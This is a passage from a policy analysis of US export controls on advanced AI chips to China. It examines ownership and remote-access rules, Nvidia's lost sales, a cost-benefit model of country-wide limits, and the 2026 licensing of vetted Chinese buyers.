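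It is less clear how much of this came from covering every buyer in China. The October 2022 rule also brought GPUs made in Taiwan under American law and tightened the terms for named military organizations. An end-user rule could have made both changes, and they, rather than the country-wide limit, could have caused the trouble at the Jiangnan Institute. The A800 comparison and the 2026 prices are better evidence of the country-wide limit's effect, but neither is precise.

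My guess is that the country-wide limit has done much more to prevent a large military data center than to keep chips out of small laboratories. A civilian front company could legally import thousands of chips under an end-user rule, but now it has to smuggle them in or find a way around the limit. A laboratory that wants a few dozen chips faces delays and higher prices, but probably still gets them quite often. Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic and adds that some military AI, particularly for recognizing objects in images, doesn't need advanced chips.

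## Why did a country-wide limit still need rules on ownership and rental?

The October 2022 limit covered chips going to China, so a Chinese company could get around it without smuggling by using chips in another country over the internet. It could buy the chips through a subsidiary there or rent them from someone else. BIS took about a year to close the first route and four years to restrict the second, and both times it had to return to rules about who the buyer was.

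### The headquarters test

Suppose a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore ordered 2,000 Nvidia H100s for a data center there in early 2023. The seller needed a license only if it knew the chips would go on to China, or if one of the older rules about users and uses applied. If the subsidiary meant to keep the chips in Singapore and none of the older rules applied, the sale was legal without a license. Engineers in Shanghai could then log in and use the chips remotely.

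The October 2023 revision, which also restricted the A800, closed this gap. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license to ship the chips to any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Sales to the Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a license because its parent was in China. They would still have needed one if a Dutch holding company had sat between the two, since the ultimate parent would have been the same.

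BIS wrote this test into the regulations as an end-user control, the kind of rule that the country-wide limit had largely replaced for powerful chips. But it was much simpler than the military rule, because the seller had to find out who owned the subsidiary but not what the subsidiary or its parent did for the PLA.

### A year of doubt

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. For the more powerful tier of chips, BIS moved the headquarters test into the same section of the regulations as this requirement, presumably because a separate test for Chinese-owned buyers seemed redundant when everybody needed a license.

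In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. But the rule's text, which now included the headquarters test, stayed in the regulations. A seller with a new order from the Singapore subsidiary could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a license. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a note by trade lawyers, describes confusion in the industry about this.

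The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question a year later, on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the license requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS was therefore enforcing the provision for buyers with a parent in China or another embargoed country, but not for most others.

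In its guidance, BIS was fairly lenient with companies that had misread the rules. Genuine data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, as long as they otherwise followed the export rules. BIS was less lenient with sellers, whom it referred to its procedure for reporting their own violations. The guidance gives no estimate of how many chips sellers had shipped without a license in the meantime.

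### Renting instead of buying

Even at its clearest, the headquarters test didn't cover rental. If the subsidiary couldn't get a license to buy, it could rent 2,000 H100s by the month from a Singaporean data center company. That company had no Chinese parent, so it had bought its chips legally, and renting them out didn't involve shipping them anywhere.

BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Both opinions came before anyone was training large language models on thousands of GPUs.

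Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Jensen Huang discussed in the Senate, shows how large this business became. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that it built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology giants. Those sales were not in themselves a violation. US officials also suspect the company of diverting chips, which would be a violation, but the company denies it.

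The old legal opinions only partly explain why the gap stayed open so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and on chip exports, and that the Commerce Department had obstructed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security finally announced a rule in November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. That is a lot to infer from one phrase, but Bessent's complaint also suggests that Commerce resisted.

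### The rule on rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center, in any country, that will provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The bureau reviews these applications case by case.

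The rule's text attaches the license requirement to the chips and makes the planned rental a reason for requiring a license, so BIS didn't have to abandon its old view of cloud computing entirely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

A "significant" amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The subsidiary's 2,000 H100s come to nearly 32 million. The new requirement would not apply if it rented 700.

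Splitting the order between two sites of the same provider wouldn't help if the sites share work and data, because BIS counts linked data centers together. Splitting it among unrelated providers might help, at least for work that doesn't need all the chips at once.

The threshold is too high to cover small military users. When Northwestern Polytechnical University's cybersecurity school rented eight H200s at a time in 2026, each contract was for about 1 percent of the threshold. The rule would not cover a rental of that size from a foreign data center, whoever the customer was. BIS justified the rule by citing the danger that Chinese companies would train or run advanced models useful for weapons and espionage, which takes many more chips.

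Unlike the old military end-use rule, the new one covers what happens after the sale. If a data center in Singapore starts selling a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies two years after its chips arrive, the operator may need a license, even if it wasn't a party to the original sale. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips, but it is weaker against one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals could be challenged.

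Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. The exemption spares a lot of harmless business, but enforcing it again requires knowing what the chips are used for. A GPU that ranks videos can be switched to training a language model, and the company that owns the building may not be able to tell which it is doing.

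The table follows the Singapore subsidiary through these changes, assuming that none of the older rules on military and other uses applies.

| Date | Does anyone need a license if it buys 2,000 H100s? | Does anyone need a license if it rents them from a Singaporean company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | No |
| Early 2026 | Yes, though some sellers were unsure | No |
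| December 2026 | Yes | Yes, but existing services have until February 17, 2027 |

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

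BIS required a license for nearly every buyer in Malaysia, including hospitals and banks with no connection to China, rather than leaving sellers to work out which data centers there had Chinese owners or customers. This is close to what it did to China in 2022. How much the requirement hurts the hospitals depends on how quickly and generously BIS decides on license applications.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and a worse status under US export rules, so Singapore has a reason to investigate data centers it might otherwise ignore.

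### How sellers and Beijing responded

Nvidia had started to act before the rule came out. Early in November, it reportedly told cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider could still have earned nearly half its revenue from Chinese customers.

Sellers became much stricter after the rule. Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). CNBC reported that by November 26, some chip sellers were telling smaller cloud companies they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms (summarized in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

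The sellers' ban goes well beyond the rule, which doesn't restrict smaller rentals and lets BIS approve larger ones. But it makes commercial sense, because a seller that accepted Chinese customers would have to estimate how much computing power each one will use and would risk a penalty if it got this wrong. Turning them all away costs the seller little as long as other buyers want the chips.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may come back if BIS grants licenses. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese AI companies may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. The firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, which would give these companies hardware to train on. At 1.5 to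 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. CNAS's estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 is far lower, at 140,000, and the two estimates are hard to reconcile unless smuggling has grown very quickly.

Beijing objected to the restrictions on November 17. The foreign ministry called them "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This time China said less about the military than about its companies' right to do business in third countries, which the rule mostly affects.

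### Is this buyer Chinese?

Under a country-wide limit, sellers don't have to ask whether a buyer is military, which can mean deciding whether a robot dog is a weapon. But once the chips can be useful outside China, sellers have to ask whether the buyer is Chinese. This is much easier to answer for an ordinary purchase, because a company's parent usually appears in its accounts, its stock exchange filings or a public register, and doesn't change whenever a laboratory signs a contract with the navy.

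Flags from an ownership check are also more likely to be correct than flags from a military screen. Suppose that 1,000 companies in Southeast Asia want AI chips, 200 of them have Chinese parents, and a check of corporate records catches 95 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 190 Chinese-owned companies and 8 others, so 96 percent of its flags are correct, compared with 27 percent for the military screen in the earlier example. The numbers in both examples are invented, but Chinese-owned companies surely make up a larger share of Southeast Asian buyers than PLA suppliers do of Chinese buyers.

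The ten companies that get through would mostly be ones that had hidden their parent companies, and they could buy chips for everyone else. A Chinese company can register a firm in Kuala Lumpur with a Malaysian director as easily as it can register one in Beijing. It can also move its real headquarters to Singapore, or take 45 percent of a joint venture and run it in practice. The November rule requires sellers and data centers to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, which should turn up some of these arrangements. It will also turn up many harmless Chinese shareholders, and somebody will have to decide which ones matter. The suspended Affiliates Rule at least gave sellers a fixed threshold of 50 percent.

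Rental is even harder to check, because the chip seller has to find out about its customer's customers, who may not have signed up yet. The rule covers indirect access, such as a Chinese company renting through a local software firm, but the data center may see only the local firm's name on the account.

Suspicious customers are easier to spot when they rent many chips. Renting 758 H100s around the clock costs about $13 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each chip. An unknown software firm with ten employees and a bill that large should make any data center owner suspicious, and the owner would have difficulty claiming later that it had noticed nothing.

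US officers can also check the answers more easily outside China, where they don't need Beijing's permission to visit. At a data center in Singapore, they could count the chips and ask to see customer contracts, though a false contract would still fool them.

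## What have the country-wide limits cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

The country-wide limits have cost American chipmakers billions of dollars in Chinese sales, mostly since 2025. They have also kept chips from Chinese companies and universities with no known military ties, and they have probably helped Huawei. Whether the limits have been worth it depends largely on how many chips the PLA needs. A limit that lets some chips through can still stop a project that needs thousands, but it will rarely stop one that needs fifty.

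### Nvidia's sales in China

At first, the limits did surprisingly little damage to Nvidia's Chinese revenue. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) breaks down revenue by where customers are headquartered and counts Hong Kong as part of China.

| Year ending in January | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
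| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers doubled in the year to January 2025, even though BIS had just extended the limit to the A800. One reason was the H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had cut down to fit the new rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the H20 had fewer processing cores, but its fast memory suited it to running trained models.

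Without the limits, Nvidia's Chinese revenue would probably have grown faster, since its revenue from American customers grew about two and a half times in the same year. The table starts after October 2022, so it has no exact baseline. CSET's estimate of $2.5 billion to $5 billion in AI chip sales to China in 2021 gives a rough idea of the earlier market, but Nvidia's figures also include gaming cards and chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

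The big losses began on April 9, 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. The government granted some licenses in August, but they brought in only about $60 million. BIS also approved AMD's MI308 for sale in China that month, and the US government expected 15 percent of the proceeds from both companies' chips.

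The $4.5 billion was mostly the cost of changing the limit abruptly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be legal and would have ordered fewer chips if it had expected the new requirement. But abrupt changes are hard to avoid, because Chinese buyers can stockpile if BIS gives a long warning.

Two rough calculations suggest how much revenue Nvidia lost over the rest of that fiscal year. If it had kept selling $4.6 billion worth of H20s a quarter, its revenue would have been about $14 billion higher over the remaining three quarters. If Chinese customers had continued to account for 19 percent of its revenue, they would have spent about $27 billion more over the year. At the company's overall operating margin of about 60 percent, that is $8 billion to $16 billion in lost profit.

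Both estimates could easily be too high. Chinese buyers may have been stocking up early in 2025 because they expected a ban, and their spending might not have grown as fast as spending on American data centers.

The Chinese government also caused some of the loss. Nvidia says Beijing has discouraged customers from buying its data center products, including those Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that after Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had made for China. So Nvidia might have lost many of these customers even if Washington had never restricted the H20.

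By January 2026 Nvidia considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center processors. Its November 2026 forecast still assumed no revenue from that market, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

### CSET's warning

In June 2022, CSET warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would "jeopardize the long-term viability of the U.S. semiconductor industry". Nvidia's results so far don't fit that warning. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier and nearly twice its revenue for the whole year to January 2024. In its previous quarterly forecast, it had told investors to assume no sales of data center processors in China.

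The lost profit was also small compared with what Nvidia earned. Even the higher estimate, $16 billion, is about an eighth of its operating profit for the year to January 2026, so the company can still pay for its research.

Nvidia's success doesn't completely refute CSET. Hardly anyone in 2022 was planning for an AI boom this large, and it would have hidden almost any loss in China. The early US controls were also far from a full embargo, as the $25 billion from Chinese customers in the year to January 2025 shows. And Nvidia gained the most from the boom, so other American chip companies may have suffered more from losing Chinese customers.

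CSET was also writing about the long term, and conceded that the question of how to manage the PLA's access involved "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". The prediction of serious damage to the industry looks wrong for the first four years, but it could still prove partly right if Chinese suppliers win Nvidia's customers in other countries.

### Civilian buyers in China

Nobody seems to have published a count of the Chinese civilian buyers that the limits have turned away. Even a full record of license refusals would omit sales for which nobody bothered to seek a license. If 3 percent of buyers serve the military, as in the earlier screening example, 97 percent of the buyers affected by a blanket refusal are civilian.

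How much these buyers lost depended on when they wanted the chips. In early 2023 a university that couldn't get A100s could buy A800s, which were somewhat slower for large training jobs. DeepSeek used the similar H800. From late 2023 the university could still buy H20s, which were much less suitable for training. After April 2025 the seller needed a license even for those. The university could then use Chinese chips, pay a smuggler or rent computing power abroad, though BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese companies in November 2026.

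Black-market prices roughly show how much buyers value the chips. A company that pays five times the American price for a server evidently expects it to be worth at least that much. A hospital that uses Huawei chips instead loses much less, perhaps some speed and the cost of adapting its software.

People will disagree about whether American policy should count these losses. For an administration that wants the largest possible lead over China, slowing a Chinese internet company is a benefit, but it is harder to see what the United States gains when a Chinese hospital or climate laboratory goes without chips.

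### What end-user rules cost

End-user rules also cost American companies money, so it would be unfair to compare the country-wide limit with a free alternative. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End User List or the Unverified List.

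The researchers matched the listings with a database of suppliers and their customers, which gave them 250 cases involving 156 American suppliers between 2010 and 2022. For each case, they estimated how the supplier's shares would normally have moved with the market and compared this with how they actually moved from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after it.

The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than expected, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and roughly $130 billion for all 156. Compared with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers didn't find enough new customers at home or in friendly countries to replace the ones they lost.

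The $130 billion is a fall in share value, not an annual loss of income. Share prices also reflect what investors fear will happen next, such as more listings. A related New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli finds that the shares later recovered. If they fell because investors sold in a hurry, much of the loss was temporary. But the recovery could also mean that investors now demand a higher return for holding riskier shares, which makes it more expensive for a company to raise money.

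The suppliers also dropped customers that BIS hadn't listed. After a listing, they ended 50 to 75 percent more of their relationships with other Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that BIS would list more companies or that these customers would resell goods to the listed ones.

A list of barred buyers can turn into an informal, partial limit on the whole country when sellers avoid innocent buyers too, with each seller deciding how far to go. A formal limit therefore adds less cost than it seems to. Critics of the country-wide limit recommend longer lists, but each new name could scare sellers away from several innocent buyers.

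In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, a study for the nonprofit research organization MITRE, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar companies that BIS had not listed, or had not yet listed. Of the 1,227 Chinese organizations on the list, they had enough financial data for 149 companies. On average, listing cut a company's revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, the ability to pay debts.

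These large effects suggest that the Entity List substantially hurt many listed companies, even though buyers can supposedly evade it easily. But the researchers couldn't see whether a listed company had moved its business to a new company. For example, Sugon's former executives built up Nettrix, so Sugon's accounts alone could have made the listing look more effective than it was.

The sample also leaves out companies that stopped reporting soon after they were listed, which makes the finding on solvency hard to interpret. The sample is mostly mid-sized companies, with average revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before listing, so the results may not apply to a company as large as Huawei.

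Together, the two studies show that end-user rules can be expensive for American sellers and harmful to Chinese buyers, which is a reason to expect the same of country-wide limits. But neither study measures the effects of the October 2022 limit, so they don't show how much more a country-wide limit costs.

### The growth of Chinese suppliers

Lost sales may matter less in the long run than Chinese buyers buying Chinese chips instead. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the Chinese military's purchase records from 2020. Bresnick estimates that Huawei will make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026.

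The limits may have helped Huawei. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy slower Huawei chips and rewrite their software for them. Once they couldn't buy the best American chips, their orders helped pay for Huawei's next design, and their engineers helped fix Huawei's software. Nvidia says more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, and its other tools. If many Chinese developers switch to Huawei's tools, foreign customers will find Huawei chips easier to use too.

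Nvidia argues that its exclusion from China has already helped competitors "build larger developer and customer ecosystems to challenge us worldwide". The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible.

The dispute is over how much of this would have happened anyway. In 2014, eight years before the country-wide limit, Beijing set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. When Washington allowed H20 sales in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. This suggests that Chinese leaders wanted to replace American chips even when they could get them. But Beijing might also have discouraged the purchases because it had learned in 2022 that Washington could cut off its supply.

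Studies suggest that earlier controls encouraged Chinese research. Albertson and colleagues' literature review describes research that found Chinese companies exposed to the 2007 military end-use rule increased research spending by roughly 50 percent. Other papers found that companies on the Entity List did more research and filed more patents.

The result for 2007 is surprising because BIS expected that rule to affect only about $5 million worth of goods a year. Either the rule discouraged far more trade than that, or the exposed companies had other reasons to spend more on research. Patents are also a weak guide to chip production. Still, the research suggests that end-user rules, too, encourage Chinese substitutes. Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones.

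A country-wide limit probably encourages them more, because it sends Huawei nearly every Chinese customer who wants a powerful chip, not just the listed ones. But Huawei also needs factories and memory. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts say Huawei made its AI chips at Chinese plants that BIS knew about but had not listed, and regard high-bandwidth memory as a major obstacle to making more. If production is the bottleneck, extra customers can't raise Huawei's output much in the short run. In that case, gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment may have helped Huawei more than the limit on chips did.

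The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want to sell China more American chips to keep it dependent on them. Others reply that this would give China the advanced chips it can't yet make in sufficient numbers while it builds its own industry. Both could be right, since a Chinese company can buy Nvidia chips today and still plan to switch to Chinese ones later.

### A simple model of the tradeoff

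A country-wide limit is better than an end-user rule if the extra leakage it prevents would do more harm than the limit's extra commercial cost. Leakage here means the PLA getting restricted chips or the use of them.

Suppose that under an end-user rule, American companies would sell a million AI chips a year to Chinese buyers, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, would reach the Chinese military. Suppose also that under a country-wide limit, smugglers would bring in 100,000 chips a year, and 1 percent of those, or 1,000, would reach the military. The limit would then keep 9,000 chips a year from the military.

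Suppose also that the companies make $10,000 in profit on each chip. They still earn this on the smuggled chips, since somebody first bought those legally. They lose it on the other 900,000, which comes to $9 billion a year, or $1 million for each chip kept from the PLA. All these numbers are invented, and the model ignores the cost of the end-user rule and the losses to Chinese civilians.

Whether $1 million per chip is a good price depends on what the PLA would do with it.

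| | Small need | Large need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips the PLA needs | 500 | 8,000 |
| Chips it gets under an end-user rule | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips it gets under a country-wide limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| What the limit achieves | Higher prices and some delay | Turns a three-month job into a two-year job |
| Extra cost per year | $9 billion | $9 billion |

#### When the PLA needs few chips

If the PLA wants 500 chips to crack passwords, run finished language models and simulate missile parts, leakage would supply 20 times that number under the end-user rule and twice that number under the country-wide limit. The country-wide limit would then cost American companies $9 billion, and the PLA would still do the same work, a little later and at a higher price.

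This is true even if the work is very dangerous. The limit's value depends on how much harm it prevents, which is very little if the PLA gets its 500 chips either way.

#### When the PLA needs many chips

If the PLA wanted 8,000 chips for three months, to train its own large model or run a huge set of weapons simulations, it would have enough under the end-user rule. With 1,000 chips under country-wide limits, the same work would take at least two years, and probably longer, because smuggled chips arrive in small batches of different types and are hard to connect into one system.

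If a 21-month delay prevented $50 billion of harm, the limit would be worth its $9 billion cost. But the PLA might never attempt such a project. If the chance of an attempt in a given year were only 10 percent, the expected benefit would be $5 billion, which is less than the cost. At these values, the limit breaks even at 18 percent.

Leakage wouldn't meet a need for 100,000 chips under either rule, but in a crisis Beijing could order civilian data centers to do the work. Under the end-user rule, it would need only a tenth of the chips that American companies had sold to China in a single year. A list of barred buyers wouldn't prevent this, because the chips' owners would be civilians until the order came. This may be the best military argument for a country-wide limit, although it gets weaker as Huawei makes more chips that Beijing could take over instead.

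### The values nobody knows

The conclusion depends heavily on the share of chips that leaks from civilian buyers. In the next table, only that share changes, and the PLA's smuggled supply stays at 1,000 chips.

| Share of legal sales reaching the PLA | Chips reaching the PLA under an end-user rule | Chips the limit keeps from the PLA | Cost of each chip kept from the PLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
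| 0.2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | $9 million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | $1 million |
| 5% | 50,000 | 49,000 | About $184,000 |

Nobody outside China knows which row is closest to the truth. The 2020 contracts CSET studied don't show what share of China's chips went to the PLA. Closer military-civil fusion would probably raise that share and so make the country-wide limit more worthwhile.

The number of chips the PLA needs is just as uncertain. Most of the orders researchers have described are small, but the PLA would probably keep a project that needs 8,000 chips secret. Estimates of smuggling differ by hundreds of thousands of chips. It is also unclear how much of Nvidia's lost business would return if Washington dropped its limits, because Beijing has its own reasons to keep American chips out. If Beijing blocked them all, the American limits would have almost no cost or benefit.

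The model also leaves out effects that are hard to price. Among the costs, it omits China's retaliation with rare earths and the revenue that Huawei may one day take from American companies abroad. Among the benefits, it ignores the effect on the PLA's use of AI models that civilian companies train on American chips. If the aim is to slow Chinese AI in general, the model is the wrong one, because each of the 900,000 chips that civilians don't get then counts as a benefit.

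If the aim is only to weaken the PLA, the limit was probably more worthwhile in 2022 than it is now. In 2022 Nvidia was still selling China billions of dollars' worth of slightly weaker chips, and the PLA had few good Chinese alternatives. In 2026 Nvidia has lost nearly all of that business, and the limit no longer keeps the PLA from getting a large computer, since 8,000 chips would be about 1 percent of Huawei's annual output. It still hurts the PLA if Huawei's chips are much worse for the work or if Chinese companies need all of them.

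## Can sales to vetted Chinese buyers replace a country-wide limit?

Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to license sales of some powerful AI chips to Chinese companies if it is satisfied about who will use them. If this vetting works, American companies can regain some lost sales without the PLA getting the chips. So far BIS has approved well-known companies such as Tencent, but also at least one that reporters struggled to find. Few of the chips seem to have reached mainland China, largely because Beijing held them back, so nobody can yet measure how many would end up with the military.

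### From the H20 to the H200

The first relaxation covered the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with the earlier limits. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. The reversal offers little evidence about vetting, because the best-known term of the deal, a 15 percent share of the proceeds for the US government, did not depend on who the buyers were.

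In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the country-wide threshold of 4,800. The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States before going to China, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff on entry.

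### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms for sales to vetted Chinese buyers on January 15, 2026. It seems to have placed its total processing performance (TPP) limit of 21,000 just above AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips are well over the limit.

The seller also has to meet several conditions. The last column of the table shows which failures of the old end-user system each condition addresses.

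| Condition | What the seller must provide | Old failure it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American supply | Evidence that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | None |
| 50 percent cap | Evidence that China will get at most half as much computing power from the product as US customers have | None, though it limits how much could leak |
| End users and end uses | Confirmation that the chips aren't for military or other barred uses, and that no barred party will get remote access | Identification |
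| Customer screening | The recipient's procedures for checking its own customers | Identification |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places | Identification |
| Trained models | Assurance that a recipient renting out computing power will not pass models trained on the chips to barred or undisclosed users | Military use of civilian models |
| Physical security | A description of how the recipient will guard the chips | Resale, partly |
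| Independent testing | An American laboratory's certificate that the chips match their specifications | None |

The cap applies to each product separately. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, like the A800, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero, so the rule gives Nvidia no reason to design another. The cap helps preserve an American lead, but it doesn't prevent a military laboratory from buying sixteen chips.

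The testing requirement can't rule out military use because it verifies the chip and not the user. A laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' computing power, memory and connection speeds. This should stop an exporter from shipping a Blackwell chip labeled as an H200. But mislabeled chips were not the problem before 2022, and the laboratory has no role after the shipment leaves the country.

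BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries and for sales to the offshore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Licensed sales therefore have to go through American customs.

### Are the conditions better than the old rules?

The end-user certification is much like the old military end-use rule, except that BIS and other departments now see every application before the chips ship. They can look up a buyer's navy contracts even if the seller didn't.

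Most information about the recipient's own customers still comes from the recipient. A Chinese cloud company has to describe how it will keep the PLA off its machines, and the seller passes this description to BIS. But the company would lose money by turning military customers away, and it might annoy Beijing.

The list of remote users at least addresses remote access, which the old rules mostly ignored. But it covers the customers the recipient intends to serve, and a cloud provider's customers change. It also depends on customers giving their real names. A military laboratory could rent computing power under a false name, just as the National University of Defense Technology used one to buy design tools from Cadence.

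The condition on trained models goes further, since it could in principle limit the PLA's use of civilian models. But a company that publishes its models for anyone to download can hardly keep them from the PLA. It is also hard for anyone outside the company to tell which chips trained a model.

Nothing in the table solves the third old problem, that American officials can't freely check what happens inside China. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate". It can also attach conditions to an individual license, but the rule doesn't make inspections a condition of sale.

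An inspector could detect resale from a large data center with modest effort. Suppose a cloud company buys 150,000 chips and secretly passes 500 of them, or one in 300, to the PLA. An inspector who asks to see 900 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − (299/300)^900). As with the older end-use checks, the visit would have to be unannounced, and it would not detect remote use of the chips.

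### Who got the licenses

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records. They cover requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, of which BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), and the rest were AMD's.

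BIS therefore approved about 26 percent of the chips that companies asked to sell. That is much more lenient than a presumption of denial, but unless most of the other requests were still pending, BIS was not approving sales automatically.

The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Bloomberg Law, cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026),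 so a buyer's presence on the list doesn't by itself show that vetting failed.

The two departments also apply different tests. The law behind the Pentagon's list covers companies that contribute to military-civil fusion, while BIS asks whether a company's activities are intended to support military uses. Tencent could meet the first test but not the second. A better database would not have settled whether to sell to Tencent, because everyone involved already knew who it was. Officials would still have had to decide how much military involvement is too much, which the January rule leaves to their judgment.

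#### A company with an empty office

Smaller buyers raise the older problem of identifying who is buying. BIS allowed a company called New Matrix to build H200s into servers. When New York Times reporters visited its registered address in a Beijing industrial park, they found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was 17 months old and wasn't listed in the building's directory, according to *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish edition of the investigation (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026).

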